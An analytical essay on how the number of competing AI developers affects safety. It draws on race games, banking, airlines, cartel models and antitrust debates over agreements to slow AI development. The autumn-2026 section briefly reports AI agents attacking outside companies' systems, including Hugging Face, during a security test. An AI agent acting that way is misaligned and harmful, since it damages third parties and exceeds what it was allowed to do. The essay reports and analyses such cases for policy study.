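If people copy a rival's risks, having more rivals could be more dangerous. Suppose each rival independently takes an unsafe step half the time. A player with one rival sees an unsafe step in 50 percent of rounds, and a player with four rivals sees at least one in 94 percent. However, players might follow the majority instead of copying a single reckless rival, and an experiment with pairs can't distinguish these behaviors.

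Every participant had a rival, so the experiment also doesn't show how people would behave without one. A setback harmed only the player who had taken the risk, so the game leaves out the harm that one developer's risks can do to others.

### Language models in larger races

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had language models play the same game and extended it to as many as five companies. In the first five rounds of two-company races, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose unsafe steps 17 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, 83 percent for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and 56 percent for people.

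Only two small OpenAI models played the larger races. The table gives their rates of unsafe steps.

| Companies | GPT-5-nano | GPT-5.4-nano |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16% | 84% |
| 4 | 27% | 87% |
| 5 | 22% | 84% |

Neither model became steadily more or less careful as the number of companies grew. Each figure comes from only 30 races, and adding a company also changed the payoffs. The companies shared a fixed benefit in every round, so when all of them chose safe steps, each gained 1 point in a race of two, a third of a point in a race of three, and nothing in a race of four, and each lost 0.2 points in a race of five. The study also had no matching two-company races, so it can't isolate the effect of the number of rivals.

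The wording of the instructions had a much larger effect. GPT-5.4-nano's rate of unsafe steps rose by 98 percentage points when the prompt gave the company's executive the greatest appetite for risk instead of the smallest. The models may also have been poor at tracking the race. Pham and colleagues tested another small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but correctly worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22 percent of the time.

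Both games differ from real AI development, where companies can talk to their rivals, must obey regulators and don't know exactly how capable their rivals are. The experiment with human players gives some support to the idea that one company's risk-taking encourages another's. Neither game shows whether five developers are more dangerous than two.

### Banks with more or less to lose

Banking has a much longer record. Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, tried to explain why American banks ran into major problems in the early 1980s, after deposit insurance had seemed to work well for most of its fifty years. Keeley hypothesized that competition had reduced the banks' charter value, the value of the future profits a bank can expect because few others may enter its market. A bank loses those profits if it fails, so a valuable charter gives it a reason to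 be cautious. Fixed-price deposit insurance removes another reason, because depositors get their money back even if the bank gambles, and the bank pays no more for insurance when it takes more risk.

Suppose a bank can either earn a guaranteed $10 million or take a gamble that earns $30 million half the time and otherwise bankrupts it, ending its charter. The gamble's earnings are worth $15 million on average to the owners, who can walk away from the losses. If the charter is worth $20 million, the safe option gives them $30 million in total and the gamble gives them $25 million on average. If competition reduces the charter's value to $5 million, the safe option gives them $15 million and the gamble $17.5 million, so they gamble.

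Keeley's 1988 working paper of the same title tested the hypothesis with data on 85 large bank holding companies from 1970 to 1986. According to *Sources of Bank Charter Value* (Furlong and Kwan, 2006), Keeley found that average charter values fell sharply in the 1970s and had only partly recovered by the mid-1980s. They tended to fall when states let banks expand more freely within their borders, as the hypothesis predicts. But looser rules on expansion across state lines had no statistically significant effect.

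The number of banks is a poor guide to how much each has to lose. Furlong and Kwan estimated that more than half of publicly traded bank holding companies had negative charter values in mid-1990, when many banks were failing, and that nearly all had positive ones by the end of 2003. Many banks merged in between, but Furlong and Kwan found little sign that mergers had increased their market power in ordinary deposits. They gave more weight to greater efficiency and a strong economy in explaining the rise in charter values.

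Boyd and de Nicoló (2005), in *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited*, judged the evidence on competition and bank risk to be mixed, and showed that concentration can make banks riskier. They argue that a bank with few competitors charges more interest, which leaves borrowers less profit from safe projects and pushes them towards risky ones. Suppose a business can earn a certain $10 million, or $18 million half the time and otherwise go bankrupt without repaying its loan. If interest costs $1 million, the safe project is worth more to the business ($9 million, against an average of $8.5 million for the risky one), but if interest costs $4 million, the risky project is worth more ($7 million on average, against $6 million).

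In *Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited*, Boyd, De Nicolò and Jalal (2006) argued that the evidence was mixed partly because most studies had measured either risk or competition well, but not both. In another version of that work, they found no evidence that competition makes banks less stable. In the model in *Competition and Risk Taking in Banking*, competition can make each bank choose safer loans, but lower profit margins still make the banks more likely to fail. Gan's second version of the AI race likewise combined more caution with more total risk.

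Under Keeley's hypothesis, a developer that expects profits even without winning the race has a reason to avoid a disaster that would destroy them, like a bank protecting its charter. If only the winner will profit, developers have a reason to hurry. Three developers with secure businesses could therefore be safer than two that expect the winner to take everything. Boyd and de Nicoló's argument would apply if high prices at a few leading developers drove customers to cheaper models with weaker safeguards.

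### Airlines before and after deregulation

Airline accidents give a more direct measure of safety. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986. When an airline's operating margin (operating profit as a share of revenue) was 7.6 percentage points higher, its accident rate the following year was 7.4 percent lower. At the rates of the early 1980s, this is a fall from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million flights. The estimate is imprecise, but the effect was larger and clearer when Rose compared each airline's more profitable years with its less profitable ones, so it's unlikely that the link exists only because some airlines have managers who are good at both profits and safety.

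The link between profit and safety seemed strongest at smaller airlines, where each extra percentage point of margin went with 4 to 8 percent fewer reports of hazardous incidents. At the six largest airlines, profits had no clear effect on accidents. Rose suggested that regulators may watch large airlines more closely and that these airlines can raise money more easily. If AI developers are similar, financial pressure would harm safety most at smaller developers. These developers add little to the effective number but can determine weakest-link risk.

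The United States deregulated airline competition in 1978, which led to lower fares and new airlines, but the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) continued to regulate safety. *Fear of Flying?* (Rose, 1991) reported that the accident rate per flight was 54 percent lower in the ten years after deregulation than in the ten years before, in line with the earlier trend. One study that Rose reviewed found that accidents caused by equipment failure, which should have increased if airlines had neglected maintenance, fell by 71 percent.

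New airlines have a mixed safety record. Barnett and Higgins, cited by Rose, estimated that a passenger's risk of death between 1979 and 1986 was 1 in 870,000 flights on new jet airlines, compared with 1 in 11.8 million on established ones. But only three of the 19 new airlines had any passenger deaths, each in a single crash. Most studies of total accidents found new airlines no worse than established ones, and one by Evans found their accident rate was roughly half as high. Evans thought closer attention from regulators might explain the lower rate.

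Safety rules probably helped make airlines safer. The FAA tightened its rules for small commuter airlines in the late 1970s, and their rate of passenger deaths fell by more than half between 1970–78 and 1979–85. The airline record therefore shows that airlines can become safer as competition increases under a common rule, but we can't tell from it how competition would have affected safety without one.

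A later study suggests that higher profits don't always mean fewer accidents. Madsen examined 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007 and found them safest when their financial results were much better or much worse than in the recent past, according to Brigham Young University. For every 10 percent that an airline's profits were above or below its goal, an accident was 7 percent less likely. This suggests that companies are most tempted to save on safety when they are close to their target. An AI developer that could narrowly meet a launch date by shortening its tests would be in a similar position.

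### When buyers reward safety

Competition can also improve safety, because customers who dislike one company's record can go to another. Klein and Leffler (1981) argued that a firm keeps its quality high if it would lose more in future sales than it could save by cheating.

Suppose a developer can save $10 million by skipping tests, but its customers would leave for good once they found out. If those customers bring in $2 million of profit a year, their future business is worth $20 million at a 10 percent interest rate, so the developer runs the tests. If competition cuts the profit to $500,000 a year, their business is worth only $5 million, and skipping the tests pays. Reputation and charter value therefore both give developers less reason to be safe when competition lowers profits. A second or third supplier lets customers switch, but a very crowded market may leave developers too little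 profit to protect.

Airline passengers seem to react to crashes, though briefly. Rose describes a study by Borenstein and Zimmerman, who found that fatal accidents had almost no effect on demand before deregulation. In 13 accidents after deregulation, airlines lost an average of 10 to 15 percent of one month's traffic in total over four months. This fits the idea that competition lets customers punish unsafe firms, but the sample is small and the estimate is barely significant.

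Investors react too. In another study that Rose reviewed, airlines lost about 2.3 percent of their share value in the two days after crashes caused by pilot error. Higher insurance costs explained a third to a half of the loss.

When a company loses value after an accident, it is hard to separate the effect of a damaged reputation from the effect of regulation. After a DC-10 crashed in Chicago in 1979, its manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, lost about 10 percent of its share value within four days and another 10 percent when the FAA grounded all DC-10s. After another DC-10 crashed in 1989, the FAA did not ground the fleet, and the shares fell no more than the market. A third of passengers who would normally have booked DC-10 flights avoided them at first, but bookings had nearly recovered within eight weeks.

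Rivals can help customers by finding and publicising one another's faults. An AI developer can test a competitor's public model and has a commercial reason to report what it finds. More rivals mean more potential accusers, but each has less to gain. In a duopoly, customers who leave one developer will mostly go to the other, while in a market of ten equal firms the accuser might gain only a ninth of them. A shared flaw also discourages accusations, because the accuser's own model has it too. The grounding of the DC-10 hurt the shares of other airlines that flew it, but not those of airlines that didn't.

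Competition for buyers can improve safety only if buyers can observe safety and the harm falls on them. Frontier AI risks differ greatly on both points.

| Risk | Can buyers observe it? | Who bears the harm? | Reward for safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| A coding agent deletes a customer's files | Yes, soon afterwards | The buyer | Strong |
| A developer leaks a customer's data | Often only after a leak | The buyer and its clients | Moderate |
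| Thieves steal a dangerous model | Rarely | Mostly other people | Weak |
| A model hides harmful aims | Not reliably | Potentially everyone | Weak |
| A model helps a criminal commit fraud | Yes | The victims | None from the criminal |

Even a buyer who cares about catastrophic risk can learn little from a developer's record. A developer with a 2 percent chance of disaster each year has an 82 percent chance of avoiding one for ten years, and a developer that is ten times safer has a 98 percent chance. Both will probably have a clean record, so buyers can't tell which one spent more on safety. Airlines have the same problem on a smaller scale. At the average accident rate of the early 1980s, an airline with 75,000 flights a year would have an accident only about once every four years.

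Some dangers involve no buyer. For example, a developer may use a powerful model only for its own research, so customers can't compare it with a competitor's. Competition can also reduce safety when the buyer wants to do harm. A criminal needs only one supplier with weak safeguards, and a market with twenty developers is more likely to include such a supplier than a market with two.

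## Agreements among developers to slow down, and competition law

Where customers do not reward safety, developers could still agree among themselves to slow capability research so that safety work can catch up, which is known as pacing. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one becomes necessary. According to Fortune (2026), the signers included Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

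Each developer can gain by breaking an agreement to slow down, and competition law may forbid such an agreement. An agreement is easier to maintain with only a few developers, but competition authorities then have more reason to be suspicious of it.

### Why each member is tempted to cheat

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both cheat than if neither does. In a hypothetical example, two developers each earn $10 billion a year if both hold back. If only one holds back, it earns $1 billion and its rival earns $16 billion. If both race, each earns $5 billion. A developer therefore earns more by racing whether its rival holds back ($16 billion instead of $10 billion) or races ($5 billion instead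 of $1 billion), so if they choose only once, both race.

Repeated dealing can change the result, because a developer that cheats may lose its rivals' future cooperation. Economists use a simple cartel model to work out when this threat is strong enough to deter cheating. In the model, *n* equal firms together earn a profit of 1 in every period in which they all keep their agreement, so each earns 1/*n*. A firm that cheats takes the whole profit for one period. The others then stop cooperating for good, and competition drives every firm's profit to zero.

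Let δ be the weight that a firm gives to the next period. If δ is 0.9, a dollar in the next period is worth 90 cents now. Keeping the agreement forever is then worth

1/*n* + δ/*n* + δ²/*n* + … = 1 / (*n*(1 − δ)),

and cheating is worth 1. Keeping the agreement is at least as good if 1/(*n*(1 − δ)) ≥ 1, which gives the textbook condition

δ ≥ 1 − 1/*n*.

To sustain an agreement, two firms need a discount factor δ (the weight they give future profits relative to current ones) of at least 0.5, five need 0.8 and twenty need 0.95. The threshold rises because each member of a larger group has a smaller share to lose by breaking the agreement and more to take from the others.

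A period in this model is the time the other members need to discover cheating and respond. The table shows how many members an agreement can hold if firms discount the future at 20 percent a year, compounded continuously.

| Time to discover cheating | δ | Largest number of members |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.98 | 60 |
| 6 months | 0.90 | 10 |
| 1 year | 0.82 | 5 |
| 2 years | 0.67 | 3 |

Better monitoring can therefore allow an agreement to include more developers. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that every frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, and called this the key step for verifying any promise to slow down. If such evaluators found cheating after six months instead of two years, the limit in the table would rise from three members to ten.

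The textbook case also assumes that the firms will keep dealing with each other. In an AI race, one developer might gain a lead that nobody can overturn, and the threat to stop cooperating would then no longer deter it from cheating. A 30 percent yearly rate of this happening would raise the discount rate from 20 to 50 percent. An agreement could then hold only four members if cheating took six months to detect, and not even two if it took two years.

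### How many firms cooperate in experiments

The condition shows when an agreement can last, but firms that could cooperate may still fail to, or may refuse to join one. In *A Simple Model of Imperfect Competition, where 4 Are Few and 6 Are Many* (1973), Reinhard Selten studied firms that can sign a binding agreement to limit output. Firms that sign cannot cheat, but any firm can stay out and benefit from the higher price that results when the others produce less.

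A simple version of the calculation shows why four is about the limit. Assume that demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, that costs are zero, and that members commit to their output before outsiders choose theirs. If all firms join, they split a profit of, say, $100 million equally. If one firm stays out, it earns $25 million regardless of how many firms are in the market. By joining, it would earn $33 million in a market of three, $25 million in a market of four and $20 million in a market of five, so with five firms each would prefer to be the only one outside.

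In experiments where people cannot talk to each other, cooperation breaks down in even smaller groups. In *Two Are Few and Four Are Many*, Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2004) had participants run firms in markets of two to five and choose how much to produce. Some pairs colluded. Groups of three tended to produce about as much as they would if each firm pursued only its own interest, and groups of four or five never colluded. *Number Effects and Tacit Collusion in Experimental Oligopolies* (Horstmann, Krämer and Schnurr, 2018) also found that collusion weakened as the number of equal firms rose from two to three to four.

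*Explicit vs. Tacit Collusion* (Fonseca and Normann, 2012) compared experimental markets of two, four, six and eight firms with and without communication. Communication raised profits in markets of every size, with the largest gains in medium-sized markets. Firms continued to collude after the experimenters stopped them from communicating. An open agreement among five or six AI developers might therefore work where silent restraint would not. But participants in these experiments soon saw the results of each round, while an AI developer can hide a training run for months.

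### How shared danger changes the calculation

In an ordinary cartel, the worst punishment is zero profit, because a firm can always leave the market. A developer that leaves the AI industry can still suffer from a catastrophe that its former rivals cause, so renewed racing can leave it with less than zero. Let *L* be each developer's expected loss per period from renewed racing, as a share of the profit that the whole industry would earn under the agreement. The largest number of members then becomes

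*n* ≤ 1 / (1 − δ − δ*L*).

If *L* is zero, the condition reduces to the textbook one. If *L* is 0.2 and cheating takes two years to discover, the limit rises from three members to five.

However, shared danger can make the threat to resume racing less believable, because developers that carry it out to punish a cheater endanger themselves too. If they would rather tolerate some cheating than restart the race, the cheater has little reason to expect punishment.

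Fudenberg and Koh model this problem with two firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. At every moment, each firm chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing). The safety threshold, the highest level of capability that current safety methods can handle, rises at a constant speed *g*, which is less than 1. A disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits is possible only while the more advanced firm is above the threshold. A firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls by a smaller amount when its rival's capability rises, so both earn more if they advance together.

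Two firms that are level with each other at the threshold can stay on it or race past it. If both race, their profits grow at some rate *q*. If both pace, their profits grow at the slower rate *gq*. Pacing together is worth at least as much as racing together if the yearly hazard λ is large enough:

λ ≥ (1 − *g*)*q*.

Suppose profits grow by 10 percent a year under racing, and the threshold moves at half of full speed. Racing then adds 5 percentage points of annual growth over pacing, so the firms do better by pacing once the hazard from racing exceeds about 5 percent a year. If the hazard grows as the firms move further above the threshold, λ is the constant hazard that would make racing as unattractive as the growing hazard does.

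What the firms actually do depends on how large the hazard is.

| Hazard | Equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Low | Both firms race |
| Intermediate | Both racing and both pacing are possible |
| High | Both firms pace |

When the hazard is high, racing at all times is no longer an equilibrium. The danger depends only on the more advanced firm, so a firm with a lead can lower it by pausing, even while its rival catches up. If the hazard is large enough, this is worth the lost profit.

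An agreement could make the most difference when the hazard is intermediate. Each firm would then pace if it expected the other to, so a promise both believe might be enough without fines or courts. When the hazard is low, a third party would have to enforce the promise. Faster safety research and more patient firms both favor pacing, but racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety research moves almost as fast as a racing firm.

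A pause does not make existing models safe. If the leading firm is already a year of full-speed progress above the threshold, and safety research raises the threshold at half that speed, the research needs two years to catch up, and the danger continues until then.

Hidden progress makes pacing harder to sustain. Fudenberg and Koh also considered firms whose new capabilities stay hidden until release. If both firms promise to move at half speed and one secretly races for six months, it gains a lead worth three months of full-speed progress before its rival can react. The longer a firm can hide its progress, the bigger the lead it can gain, which makes cheating more attractive. Their model has only two firms, so it gives no upper limit on how many could pace together, but each additional developer is another that might be hiding its progress.

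### When one developer slows down alone

A developer could also slow down without an agreement. In the main scenario of the takeoff model described earlier, Gan found that restraint by one of three developers achieves about 27 percent of the risk reduction from a common rule. Since a common rule lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 6 percent, one developer's restraint would lower it to about 56 percent. The other two developers slow down in response, but only partly.

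Most of this gain comes from the assumption that each developer creates a third of the hazard. If the other two did not react, the probability would still fall to about 61 percent. With ten equal developers and the same total hazard, one developer's restraint would lower the probability only to about 71 percent. If the danger depends only on the most advanced developer, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, a pause by one of several equal leaders does not reduce the danger unless the others follow.

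Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy promised to pause if the company's models became more capable than its safety measures could handle. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Critics later held this against the company, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). An essay from the Anthropic Institute later argued that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider deliberation that is missing. Anthropic expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) quotes the essay and notes that no developer stopped when a 2023 open letter asked them all to pause for six months, because none could be confident that the others would follow.

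Joint promises about safety may not slow the race either. Five AI developers and the chipmaker Nvidia joined the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. They promised safety controls and audits, but the accord doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. In Gan's model, the audits could lower risk, but each developer would still gain as much from going faster.

In the same model, developers could slow the race without a limit on anyone's speed. If they all published their capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each would bear all the danger that its research added. They would then choose the same pace as under a common rule. In practice, companies publish late and keep some work private, and foreign rivals would read the findings too.

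### Developers outside the agreement

Outsiders' progress limits how long the members of an agreement can go slowly without losing their lead. If the members have a lead equal to six months of full-speed progress and cut their speed in half, an outsider at full speed catches up in a year.

American developers' lead may be about that long. Chris Meserole, who heads the industry's Frontier Model Forum, testified that American models once led foreign ones by 12 to 18 months and that the lead had shrunk to four to six months, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026). He attributed part of the change to distillation, in which a developer trains its model on a better model's answers.

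Some outsiders would also slow down when the leaders do, because they rely on distillation and would have fewer new models to copy. If the outsider in the example could manage only three-quarters of full speed without better models to copy, it would need two years to catch up instead of one. The members could gain more time by limiting who can use their newest models, but the agreement is another case of weakest-link risk, because the outsider could copy a comparable model if even one member released it to everyone.

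New companies can be outsiders as well. The Frontier Model Forum includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not SpaceXAI or any startups. As in Selten's model, a company gains most if it stays outside an agreement while the others hold back. Amodei's plan therefore has three steps. Anthropic would accept outside evaluators immediately, companies in democratic countries would then coordinate their standards and speed, and their governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian countries. The last step affects the arithmetic above most. Amodei expected some steps to be much harder than others.

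### Why a safety agreement can look like a cartel

Three developers may be able to keep an agreement to slow down because they can watch each other and each has a large market share to lose. The same conditions would help them keep an agreement on prices. A slowdown can also raise profits. If three developers each spend $40 billion a year on new models, and a joint slowdown cuts that spending by a quarter, each saves $10 billion a year without losing customers to a rival with a better model. A regulator therefore can't tell from the agreement alone whether its members want safety or money.

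In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason. They ask whether an agreement harms competition, whether it also has benefits for competition, and whether the firms could get those benefits in a less harmful way. Some agreements, such as those to fix prices or limit output, are illegal per se, which means courts condemn them without considering the reasons for them.

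A joint pause is, in form, an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products. Felstead argues that a court could therefore treat it as a limit on output and hold it illegal per se. Safety might not be a valid defense even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineering association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would make structures dangerous. The Supreme Court rejected this defense as a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act".

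That precedent is a problem for AI developers, because the case for pacing also rests on the claim that competition is dangerous. Felstead sees a possible difference, since AI catastrophes would mostly harm people who are not customers, and a court might be more lenient towards pauses that depend on monitored tests. But a company's lawyers must also consider years of litigation, damages of three times the actual loss, and state lawsuits that federal officials cannot stop.

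The legal risk of a pause depends on its design. Alaga and Schuett proposed a scheme in 2023 in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other developers then pause similar work until the problem is dealt with. The legal risk is low if each company decides for itself whether to pause, because there is no agreement, and high if they all sign a contract to pause. In an intermediate version, each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and triggers the pauses. This is easier to defend than a joint contract, but one company's failed test still stops another company's work.

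Competition law thus discourages the features that help sustain cooperation in a repeated game. Notification and verification shorten the time it takes to detect cheating, and penalties make cheating less attractive. But as Felstead points out, all three also give a court evidence that competitors made an agreement and what its terms were.

### Separate tests for information, standards and speed

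Developers can cooperate on safety without agreeing to slow down. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists forms of cooperation that include testing each other's models, reporting incidents, pooling computing power and writing common standards. The legal risk depends on what the developers agree to do.

| Agreement | Example | Usual legal test | What raises the risk |
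|---|---|---|---|
| Information sharing | Warning rivals about a new method of attack | Rule of reason | Exchanging prices, costs or launch plans |
| Safety standards | Common tests for dangerous capabilities | Rule of reason | Excluding rivals without a good safety reason |
| Limits on speed | A joint six-month delay | Possibly illegal per se | The agreement to limit output itself |

The number of firms is part of the legal test for information sharing. In *United States v. United States Gypsum* (1978), the Supreme Court named the structure of the industry and the nature of the information as the most important factors in judging exchanges between sellers. One rival's launch date can help a developer decide how long to delay its own model in a market of three firms, but the developer learns much less about the competition from that date in a market of thirty. A warning about a security flaw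 is less sensitive in either market because it contains little information about prices or plans.

Safety standards can help customers and still exclude competitors. In the dispute that led to *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring recruited 230 people to join a fire-safety association and vote against a proposal to approve plastic pipes. The proposal lost by four votes. The Supreme Court held that the steel companies were not immune from antitrust liability. A group of AI developers could similarly misuse a standard, for example by requiring a test that only its members' computing systems can run.

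In Gan's model, a standard also reduces risk much less on its own than when combined with a speed limit. Making every developer spend 25 percent of its computing power on safety instead of 5 percent lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 54 percent if they continue to race. If they also coordinate their research speed, the probability falls to 4 percent. The agreements with the least legal risk would therefore leave most of the danger in place, at least under the model's main assumptions.

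Some agreements fall between a safety standard and a limit on output. If all developers must pass a test before releasing a model, each can still release as soon as its own model passes. But if they must all wait until the slowest developer has passed, the standard becomes a limit on output.

### The proposed exemption

Companies may avoid lawful cooperation if they are unsure whether it is lawful. In late 2024, the two federal antitrust agencies, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, withdrew the general guidelines on cooperation between competitors that they had published in 2000. Meserole testified that antitrust concerns had made members of the Frontier Model Forum cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation, and had kept them from discussing how to counter it. A Just Security article that supports an antitrust exemption quotes this testimony. Its writers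 are from the Law Reform Institute, which advised the sponsors of a bill to create such an exemption. The article also acknowledges that competition and personal rivalries may limit cooperation.

The bipartisan bill is the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), which Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced in July with Representatives Bob Latta and George Whitesides. It covers six kinds of risk, including theft or distillation by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, help with weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control over AI, and AI that improves itself in dangerous ways.

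The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026), from Senator Schiff's office, presents the bill mainly as a way to share information about threats, which existing law already allows for ordinary cybersecurity. The bill's exemption would let companies exchange information and help each other to reduce a covered risk. It would also let them agree to delay or limit the training, testing, release or use of AI, if they first sent the Justice Department a written notice describing the risk and the planned restriction. They would not need the department's approval, and the notice would not be public.

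To use the exemption in court, a company would have to prove that it acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of reducing a covered risk. The bill defines "exclusive purpose" to mean that no more than an insubstantial part of the action served another purpose. The government could still ask a court to stop an agreement if the companies failed to prove this, or if the agreement was likely to increase the covered risks overall.

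The exclusive-purpose rule would be hard to apply to a slowdown that both reduces danger and saves each member $10 billion. A court would have to decide whether the saving was a purpose or only a side effect. The bill says that its information-sharing part does not permit price-fixing or dividing up a market, but it does not say this about joint delays, which are subject to the purpose test and the government's power to go to court.

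The precedent for the AI bill is a cybersecurity law. In 2014, the two antitrust agencies found that some companies were reluctant to share information about cyber threats, and announced that antitrust law should not prevent such sharing. The announcement did not protect the companies from private lawsuits or state law, so Congress passed an exemption 20 months later. That exemption covered information and assistance, so it is a better precedent for that part of the AI bill than for the part that would allow competitors to delay products together.

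The bill's exemption could make cooperation more stable by letting members of an agreement monitor each other openly, but it would not require or induce other developers to join.

### The dispute in autumn 2026

Supporters had already tried to pass an exemption as part of a larger bill. A June amendment posted by the House Rules Committee (2026) contains similar language, but would have required companies to notify the FTC as well as the Attorney General. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defense policy bill earlier in the year, but that attempt failed.

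The question became more prominent in September, when Amodei called for companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and limits on the speed of AI progress. He acknowledged that some of this was legally difficult and would need government support. He made the call partly because OpenAI's AI agents had attacked the computer systems of outside companies, including the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, during a security test. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had already said after the incident that the industry might have to pace AI development. Altman and Elon Musk both responded favorably to Amodei's proposal (Karpf, 2026, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*).

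In a letter on the New York State Assembly's website (2026), the lawmakers who led the writing of three state laws on frontier AI also urged developers to work together to prevent a catastrophe caused by their rush to build more capable systems.

FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson was more doubtful. Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, reported that Ferguson said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. A month earlier, he had described competition among model developers as healthy and pointed to their almost weekly releases, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). He would probably be wary, then, of a plan to make releases less frequent.

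The Trump administration made a similar charge, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. A moat is an advantage that protects a company from competitors. Karpf agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objected to letting the industry regulate itself and noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. Hanley and Rao (2026) called the exemption request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

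Whether a slowdown protects the leaders depends on whom it limits and how. If only the leaders slow down, followers have more time to catch up. If a rule limits how fast every developer may improve, followers can't overtake the leaders, so the current ranking may last. A limit on capability would instead let followers catch up to the leaders but stop anyone from going further for a time. Under any of these designs, costly safety requirements could still keep small companies out.

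For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts of different political views whether cooperation to slow AI needs special protection. Many thought existing law was flexible enough, and most rejected a formal exemption, but many wanted guidance from the antitrust agencies. One warned that industries have long used safety as a pretext for standards that harm competition. Another wanted guidance because weighing safety against competition might conflict with the *Professional Engineers* decision, and because agencies can correct guidance more easily than Congress can correct a law.

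Guidance would probably be enough for sharing threat information and for many safety standards, since the rule of reason can already permit them. In an earlier article for Lawfare, Felstead suggested that the agencies announce that they will judge good-faith safety research under that rule. A joint limit on development speed is harder to protect with guidance, which does not bind courts, private plaintiffs or states. Companies can also ask the agencies about a specific plan, but the answer often takes months.

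Congress could avoid the problem by setting the limit itself. Felstead points out that a company is not conspiring with its competitors if it stops because a law requires it to. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation that would include risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Such a law would not depend, as a voluntary agreement does, on each member's fear of losing the others' cooperation. It would bind domestic developers that refuse to join a voluntary agreement, but not developers in other countries.

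## Reducing the field to one project

A legal speed limit would restrain many developers at once, but some people would prefer to have only one developer. In Gan's model of the race, a single developer has no rivals, so it accepts delay as readily as several developers do under a common rule. Choi and colleagues found that a monopolist may still release a model earlier than is good for the public.

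### Merger, nationalisation or a treaty

The simplest route is a merger of companies. AI Impacts' *Horizontal and Vertical Integration* argues that one safety-conscious company with a clear lead could move cautiously, while several might take more risks to get ahead. It quotes the blogger Scott Alexander's speculation that DeepMind, now part of Google, once hoped to gather all AI talent in one place so that careful people could check their work without racing. OpenAI's 2018 charter promised that if a safety-conscious project with compatible values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing and help it. A milder version, which Dziuda described to UChicago Harris, would limit the number of competitors and support those that remain.

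Competition law makes a merger of the leading developers unlikely. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are instead planning a joint standards body for AI safety, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. The field could still shrink without a plan if dominant firms absorb their rivals after a crash, as Wheeler (2026) warned in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*.

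A national government could instead merge all the projects in its territory, or close all but the leading one. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) called AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not control. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the US government own half of each large AI company. The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also cites press reports that senior Trump administration officials held preliminary talks with companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic about the federal government owning shares in them or sharing their profits.

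Part-ownership doesn't reduce the number of developers, and its effect on the race depends on what the government does with its shares. A government that owned half of two rivals and directed both would gain nothing when one took customers from the other, so it could end the race between them. If it only collected dividends, their managers would compete as before. Part-ownership would also give the government a new reason to oppose delay, since a pause that cost a company $10 billion in profit would cost the government $5 billion. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute opposes every version of public ownership because officials would have to choose which firms and technical approaches deserve support. He prefers broad taxes and general regulation.

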